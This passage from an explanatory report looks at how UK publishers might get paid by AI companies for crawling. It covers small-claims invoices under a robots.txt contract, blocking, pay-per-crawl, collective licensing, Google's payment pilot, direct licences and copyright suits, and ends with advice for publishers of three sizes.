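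The result would have more effect in later cases between the same two parties. If OpenAI defended the case and the judge decided that the publisher's notice created a contract, OpenAI couldn't normally reopen that question when the publisher sued over later visits under the same terms. A default judgment would settle much less, because nobody would have argued or decided the point.

The value of a win to other publishers depends on why the publisher won. A reasoned decision that a robots.txt notice bound a crawler's owner would be worth quoting in every letter before claim, even though no judge would have to follow it. A win that depended on the publisher having written to the company three times would help only publishers that had also written. If the company lost because it missed the hearing, the decision would have little use beyond publicity.

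A publisher would need to reach the High Court or the Court of Appeal to get a ruling that other courts must follow. An appeal from a small claim normally goes to a more senior county court judge, whose decision doesn't bind other courts either. *ParkingEye v Beavis* became the leading case on parking charges only because Beavis kept appealing, all the way to the Supreme Court. Few publishers could afford to go that far without the support of a trade body or sympathetic lawyers.

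An AI company can also prevent a precedent by paying. If it thinks a publisher has unusually good evidence and a sympathetic judge, it can pay £500 and the court fees before the hearing without admitting that it owed anything. It can then contest a weaker claim, such as one from a publisher that put a link in its footer but never wrote a letter.

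## What the invoices have produced, and the other ways to be paid

No AI company appears to have paid an invoice under the Search-Only Contract. A search of the web, including news sites, on 6 December 2026 found no payment, reply, court claim or judgment, and no named publisher that had adopted the contract since its launch. The last public news of the invoices dates from early July.

### The first six months

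On 18 June, three days after the launch, Ponsford wrote that Chris Dicker of Candr Media "could send" thousands of invoices, which suggests that Dicker had not started. Rosewell told MediaCat that by 1 July Dicker had billed the AI companies and created a program to send invoices and file claims automatically. The MediaCat article doesn't give the number of invoices or their total.

Rosewell had revived an old blog to test the contract, and had sent invoices of his own to Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and "Grok". Grok is a chatbot, so that invoice should have gone to its developer, xAI. He can use a blog to find out whether an AI company answers an invoice, but it is a poor test of the fee, because the fee is hardest to justify on a site without a licensing business.

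Rosewell expected court actions to be public by September, which was optimistic but possible. If Dicker had filed a claim in late July against a company with an English address and the company had ignored it, he could have had a default judgment by the end of August. But if the company had defended the claim, the hearing would be around July 2027 at the average pace of small claims, so the lack of a judgment by December proves little.

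No claim has been publicised. Courts don't announce small claims, and a company could have settled in secret, but MOW wants publicity and Dicker had the software ready. The most likely explanations are that the publishers haven't filed yet or are still trying to serve papers on American companies. On the day of the interview, Rosewell had just heard that a "large UK publisher" had decided to use the contract. If the publisher went ahead, it hasn't publicised the decision.

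### Whether enough small claims would force a negotiation

According to Ponsford, Cowen predicted at the launch that AI companies would be "forced to the negotiating table" if enough publishers took part. Rosewell told MediaCat he hoped the companies would then ask MOW to introduce them to its publishers.

If 500 publishers each claimed £10,000 a month, as in the LinkedIn scenario, they would be seeking £60 million a year, or about $80 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of around $400 billion in 2025, so it takes in $80 million in less than two hours. OpenAI, with reported revenue of about $13 billion that year, would need a little over two days. Both comparisons assume that the publishers aim every claim at one company and win them all.

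Legal fees could add a lot to the bill. If a company's lawyers charged £5,000 to defend each small claim, defending 6,000 claims a year would cost £30 million, which the company normally couldn't recover even if it won. Licensing might be cheaper. Paying each of the 500 publishers $55,000 a year, roughly what one mid-sized participant has earned so far from a Google pilot scheme, would cost $27.5 million, or about £21 million.

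This is the best case for MOW's theory, but the courts would probably let only a few test cases go ahead. Ten test cases at £100,000 each would cost the company £1 million, and if it won them, most of the other claims would fail. Meanwhile, the publishers would have spent £2.7 million a year on filing fees. The campaign also started with 31 websites, three of them owned by F-At, rather than 500 publishers.

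A binding court ruling would put far more pressure on the companies than a large number of undecided claims. If an appeal court held that a notice in robots.txt creates a debt, any website could rely on the ruling. If 10,000 sites charged for daily visits, one AI company would owe £1.8 billion a year, almost a fifth of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. But that risk also gives the companies a strong reason to fight the first serious case hard, or to settle it before a judge decides.

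They could also respond much more cheaply by programming their crawlers to skip every site that links to the contract. That would please a publisher that mainly wants the scraping to stop, but one that needs the income would get nothing. A company is more likely to pay if the content is hard to replace. If Trusted Reviews disappeared from ChatGPT, OpenAI could use another site's phone reviews.

Ten publishers that together produced most British cycling journalism might therefore have more bargaining power than 500 unrelated sites. F-At's Tony Farrelly argued at the launch that independent publishers would have to "band together and do it ourselves". They should take legal advice first, though, because UK competition law restricts agreements between competitors to fix a price or boycott a customer. MOW's contract should help because it lets each site choose its own fee, but rivals planning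 to charge the same £500 would need to be careful.

### What the AI companies say they will pay for

Before the CMA's June order, Google's head of public policy for copyright, Roxanne Carter, told UK lawmakers that the company would pay for controlled access to material such as archives and private datasets, Digiday's *The Rundown* reports. It would not pay to train models on web pages outside a paywall. Google regards training as statistical analysis, not copying.

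Carter also said that, in Google's view, copyright may apply to an AI answer that includes a brand, link or attribution, but doesn't apply to one that includes none of these. MOW's chatbot test, the publishers' favourite evidence, relies on answers that do include them, for which Google accepts that it might owe something. Awkwardly, the distinction means that an AI company could reduce its legal risk by removing the link to the publisher. Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, the American trade body, called Google's willingness to pay "mostly immaterial", since the law decides what Google owes.

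Google has itself objected to scraping. In December 2025 it sued the scraping company SerpApi over copyrighted content in Google's search results. Google's general counsel, DeLaine Prado (2025), in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, accused SerpApi of violating the choices of websites about "who should have access to their content". A publisher might quote her in a letter before claim, but she also wrote that Google honours websites' crawling instructions. Google can follow those instructions and still deny that a website's notice obliges it to pay for scraping.

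OpenAI's latest offer gives websites a better way to refuse AI training, but the announcement didn't mention money. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, published on 30 October 2026, the company promised to honour a shared robots.txt signal that sites can use to say whether AI developers may train on their content. On the same day, OpenAI published another post, "Fair use benefits everyone", named after the American copyright defence it relies on.

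Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, wrote the technical draft behind the signal. A site adds one rule for "__usage_ai-training" to its robots.txt file instead of a separate rule for each company. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Anthropic has begun implementing the signal, Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google is aiming for some time that year. OpenAI has given no date beyond "the coming months". Meta welcomed the idea without committing to it.

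If a site doesn't use the signal, the companies will assume they may train on its content, and one of them could tell a judge that the publisher had a free, standard way to object and didn't use it. A publisher following MOW's plan can remove that argument by adding the signal alongside the contract. But Google plans to treat the signal as a block on Google-Extended, which also controls whether the Gemini apps can use the site in their answers, so the site could lose its links there.

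The signal doesn't stop crawlers from visiting, either. It covers how a company uses a page after fetching it, so a company could obey the signal and still be charged a fee under the contract. A judge might find it hard to see what the company had done wrong.

### Blocking the bots

Blocking is the quickest remedy and the one most large publishers have chosen. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* reported on an analysis of almost 100 top news sites in Britain and the United States, which found that 79 per cent blocked at least one training crawler and 71 per cent blocked bots that fetch pages to answer questions. The BBC and The New York Times blocked every bot in the analysis.

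A robots.txt rule takes a few minutes to write, but some bots ignore it. A network such as Cloudflare can block their requests, and Cloudflare offers this even on its free plan. Bots that pose as ordinary readers may still get through. Site owners need to handle Google separately, through the opt-out that the CMA ordered.

Figures from Trusted Reviews suggest that a publisher loses few readers by blocking chatbots. But blocking them also means giving up its best claims under MOW's contract, which are for pages that its server delivered, so the publisher has to decide for each AI company whether to block it or send it invoices.

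Blocking earns nothing by itself. Cloudflare's theory is that blocking makes content scarce, and scarcity creates buyers, but one small site can't make phone reviews scarce by blocking every crawler. A year after its campaign to block AI crawlers began, Cloudflare announced in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that "a market for monetized content is here". IT Brief New Zealand reported Cloudflare's count of more than 50 major licensing agreements between publishers and AI platforms in the past year. Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, and the count doesn't establish that blocking led to the deals.

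Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company that works with independent websites, told Digiday that if publishers broadly blocked the other AI companies, they would expose how much power Google has and might push it towards concessions, but he called this "a long game".

### Charging before the bot reads

Some publishers now ask for payment before they send a crawler the page. The web's code for this, 402 ("payment required"), went almost unused for decades. When a crawler requests an article under Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, it receives the code and a price instead. To get the article, it must repeat the request and agree to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the publisher.

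This solves the worst legal problem with MOW's contract. A crawler that promises to pay the stated price has accepted the terms before getting the article, much like a shopper who clicks "buy", so nobody has to argue about whether a comment in robots.txt gave reasonable notice. Publishers also have no debt to chase, because a company can't get the page without paying unless it disguises its bot.

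Charging for crawling works only if someone is willing to pay. Cloudflare launched Pay Per Crawl in July 2025 as a private trial and invited publishers and AI companies to apply. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (July 2026) reported that the company had recently rolled out what was essentially "a bot paywall". No total for what publishers have earned from it appears to be public. The potential market is large, though most bots have been getting pages free. Bots made up 57.4 per cent of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network by early June, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare ties AI payouts to citations*.

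A single website owner can build something similar. *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a page that charges AI agents, programs that browse and act for a user, a penny before they can read it. Mohanadasan watched Anthropic's Claude pay. It would take at least 50,000 such payments to match one of MOW's £500 fees. An agent doing a task for a particular person also has a reason to pay that a crawler collecting billions of pages lacks.

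Cloudflare has since begun to turn Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, and the trials Conroy describes involve two AI search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com. Ceramic will pay participating publishers when their content appears in its search results. It will also tell them which queries their pages answered and where they ranked, which publishers currently have to guess. Both companies are much smaller than the five businesses Rosewell billed, none of which has announced that it will pay this way.

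### Really Simple Licensing and SPUR

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is the closest alternative to MOW's contract. The Reuters Institute explains that it is a non-profit with two parts. The first is a standard way for a website to state its licensing terms so that software can read them. The second is an organisation that manages rights collectively for its members, much like the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. An AI company could make one agreement with this organisation and pay it, and the organisation would then divide the money among thousands of sites.

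Unlike MOW's contract, RSL gives paying companies a licence to use the content. But RSL can't make anyone sign, and when it launched in September 2025, no leading AI company had committed to pay. The two schemes could work together if the threat of claims under MOW's contract made a collective licence more attractive. A publisher using both would have to make sure their terms don't conflict.

Rijo reported in October that SPUR, a coalition whose founders include the BBC, the Financial Times and the Guardian, had published version 1.0 of a standard for tracking AI companies' use of content. Reliable tracking would help with almost every other method of payment, since publishers can't properly charge per use or support an invoice if they can't count the uses. The standard doesn't itself provide payment, and it would reveal what happens inside AI companies' systems only if those companies cooperated.

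### Google's pilot and the big licences

Google pays some publishers for AI answers, despite its position on training. *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* (Rijo, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Information into Google's "AI contribution pilot", which pays participants when their pages contribute to answers in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini app. One early entrant makes more than $1 million a year, and a later one has collected $50,000 to $60,000 so far. Several small sites have received less than $1,000 over several months, and for several small and midsize sites the payments equal less than 0.1 per cent of advertising revenue.

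If Google paid a single £500 invoice (about $665), a small site might receive as much as it would from several months in the pilot, but only the pilot actually pays.

Google has not told participants how it calculates the amounts, which change from month to month. Its help pages say a site earns money only when its content contributes significantly while the model is writing the answer. A page that only confirms a fact, or that Google links to afterwards, earns nothing. This distinction also weakens MOW's chatbot test against Google, which could say it added the link after writing the answer.

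A publisher in the pilot has to leave its content in Google's AI services and accept Google's programme terms. It would probably struggle to invoice Google £500 for the same use, because a written agreement overrides MOW's contract. Several larger publishers have refused to join because they hope for a better offer. They may be right to worry about the price. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) warns that the prices and deal structures companies are setting now "will be difficult to dislodge".

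The largest sums go to publishers that negotiate directly. Tobitt lists a deal in which Meta pays News Corp up to $50 million a year for its content. OpenAI's agreements with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year. Google recently signed deals with CNN and with Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, and Microsoft signed one with Australia's Nine Entertainment. According to Digiday, Microsoft's marketplace for AI content also gives publishers new leverage.

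These are big companies with large archives and a steady supply of news. A small site has more trouble even getting a meeting. Mumsnet, the British parenting forum, approached OpenAI about a licence and says the company lost interest because it wanted data not easily accessible online. Google's offer is likewise to pay for controlled access, so a publisher whose articles are all free on the web has little to sell until it blocks the bots.

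### Suing for copyright

Mumsnet went on to sue. So have dozens of others, and by November 2026 the owners of some 400 American local newspapers had joined together to sue OpenAI and Microsoft. A copyright claim needs no agreement between the parties, and a win can be worth far more than £500, but the wait is long. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and in November 2026 the two companies were still relying on fair use as a defence. The paper's legal bill by June was about as much as Amazon reportedly pays it each year for an AI licence.

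The biggest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors for about half a million books, or roughly $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees. Anthropic had downloaded the books from pirate libraries. In 2025 Judge William Alsup, who had earlier dismissed X's claim against Bright Data, ruled that training on books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled over the pirated copies, so the payment doesn't set a price for an article that a publisher put on the open web.

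The settlement also left out books whose owners had not registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. A British website can sue in America without registering its articles, but it generally can't claim the fixed damages that make such cases worthwhile for lawyers, and few small publishers register product reviews.

Lawsuits sometimes lead to licences. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement with it, shortly after announcing a separate deal with Google. Rosewell hopes for the same result, but Folha is one of Brazil's leading newspapers, and it sued in its own name for more than a few hundred pounds.

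For a small British publisher, the more realistic copyright case is a small claim in the Intellectual Property Enterprise Court. This would suit a publisher that finds a chatbot repeating several of its paragraphs almost word for word, but not one whose site the chatbot used only for facts.

The table compares the methods as they stood in early December 2026.

| Method | Who can use it | Cost to the publisher | Speed | Money so far |
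|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOW's contract and a small claim | Any website owner | £109 to £801 in court fees, plus staff time | About a year if defended | None reported |
| Blocking | Any website owner | Little or nothing | The same day | None directly |
| Pay-per-crawl or pay-per-use | Mainly Cloudflare customers in its schemes | Setting up, and any readers lost | As soon as an AI company agrees to pay | No total reported |
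| Really Simple Licensing | Any website owner | Little | Depends on AI companies signing | No total reported |
| Google's pilot | About 100 publishers | Leaving content in Google's AI | Months | From under $1,000 to over $1 million a year |
| Direct licence | Mostly large publishers | Lawyers and managers' time | Months or longer | $3 million to $50 million a year in the deals above |
| Copyright suit | Large publishers, or groups | Up to millions | Years | $1.5 billion agreed for authors; nothing yet for The New York Times from OpenAI |

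### What three publishers might do

A solo blogger should probably first decide whether AI traffic does any harm. If it slows the site or raises the hosting bill, blocking is free and works the same day. If the blogger wants chatbots to mention the site, it may be better to let in the search bots and use the shared signal to refuse training. RSL's terms are easy to add, and charging a penny a page is a reasonable experiment for a blogger who is interested in trying it.

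The blogger can link to MOW's contract as well, which is free, but preparing to sue for £500 would be a poor use of one person's time. One invoice and one letter are enough to find out whether a company answers.

A specialist site with 25 staff, such as Trusted Reviews, has more to gain. It should block most AI bots at the network level and consider applying to Cloudflare's payment schemes. Before accepting any offer of a place in Google's pilot, it should ask how much similar sites earn. The Information found that sites about niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tended to earn more, so a cycling or camera site might earn more than the $1,000 figure.

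A publisher of this size could also bring one careful claim under the contract. It could choose a company whose crawler identifies itself, write to it with the price, and leave that crawler unblocked for a month while blocking the rest. If the crawler kept coming, 20 daily visits would support a claim for £10,000, though the publisher shouldn't budget for that money. Before starting, it should ask its trade body or other adopters to share the cost, because they would all learn from the result.

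A national newspaper has little use for £500 invoices. If an AI company visited every day and paid every bill, the paper would receive £182,500 a year. OpenAI's deal with the Indian Express Group is reportedly worth about twelve times as much. The newspaper should block the bots, seek a direct licence and keep the option of a copyright claim, as many already do. It might also help smaller publishers by paying for an appeal in one of their cases, since few others in Britain could afford to.
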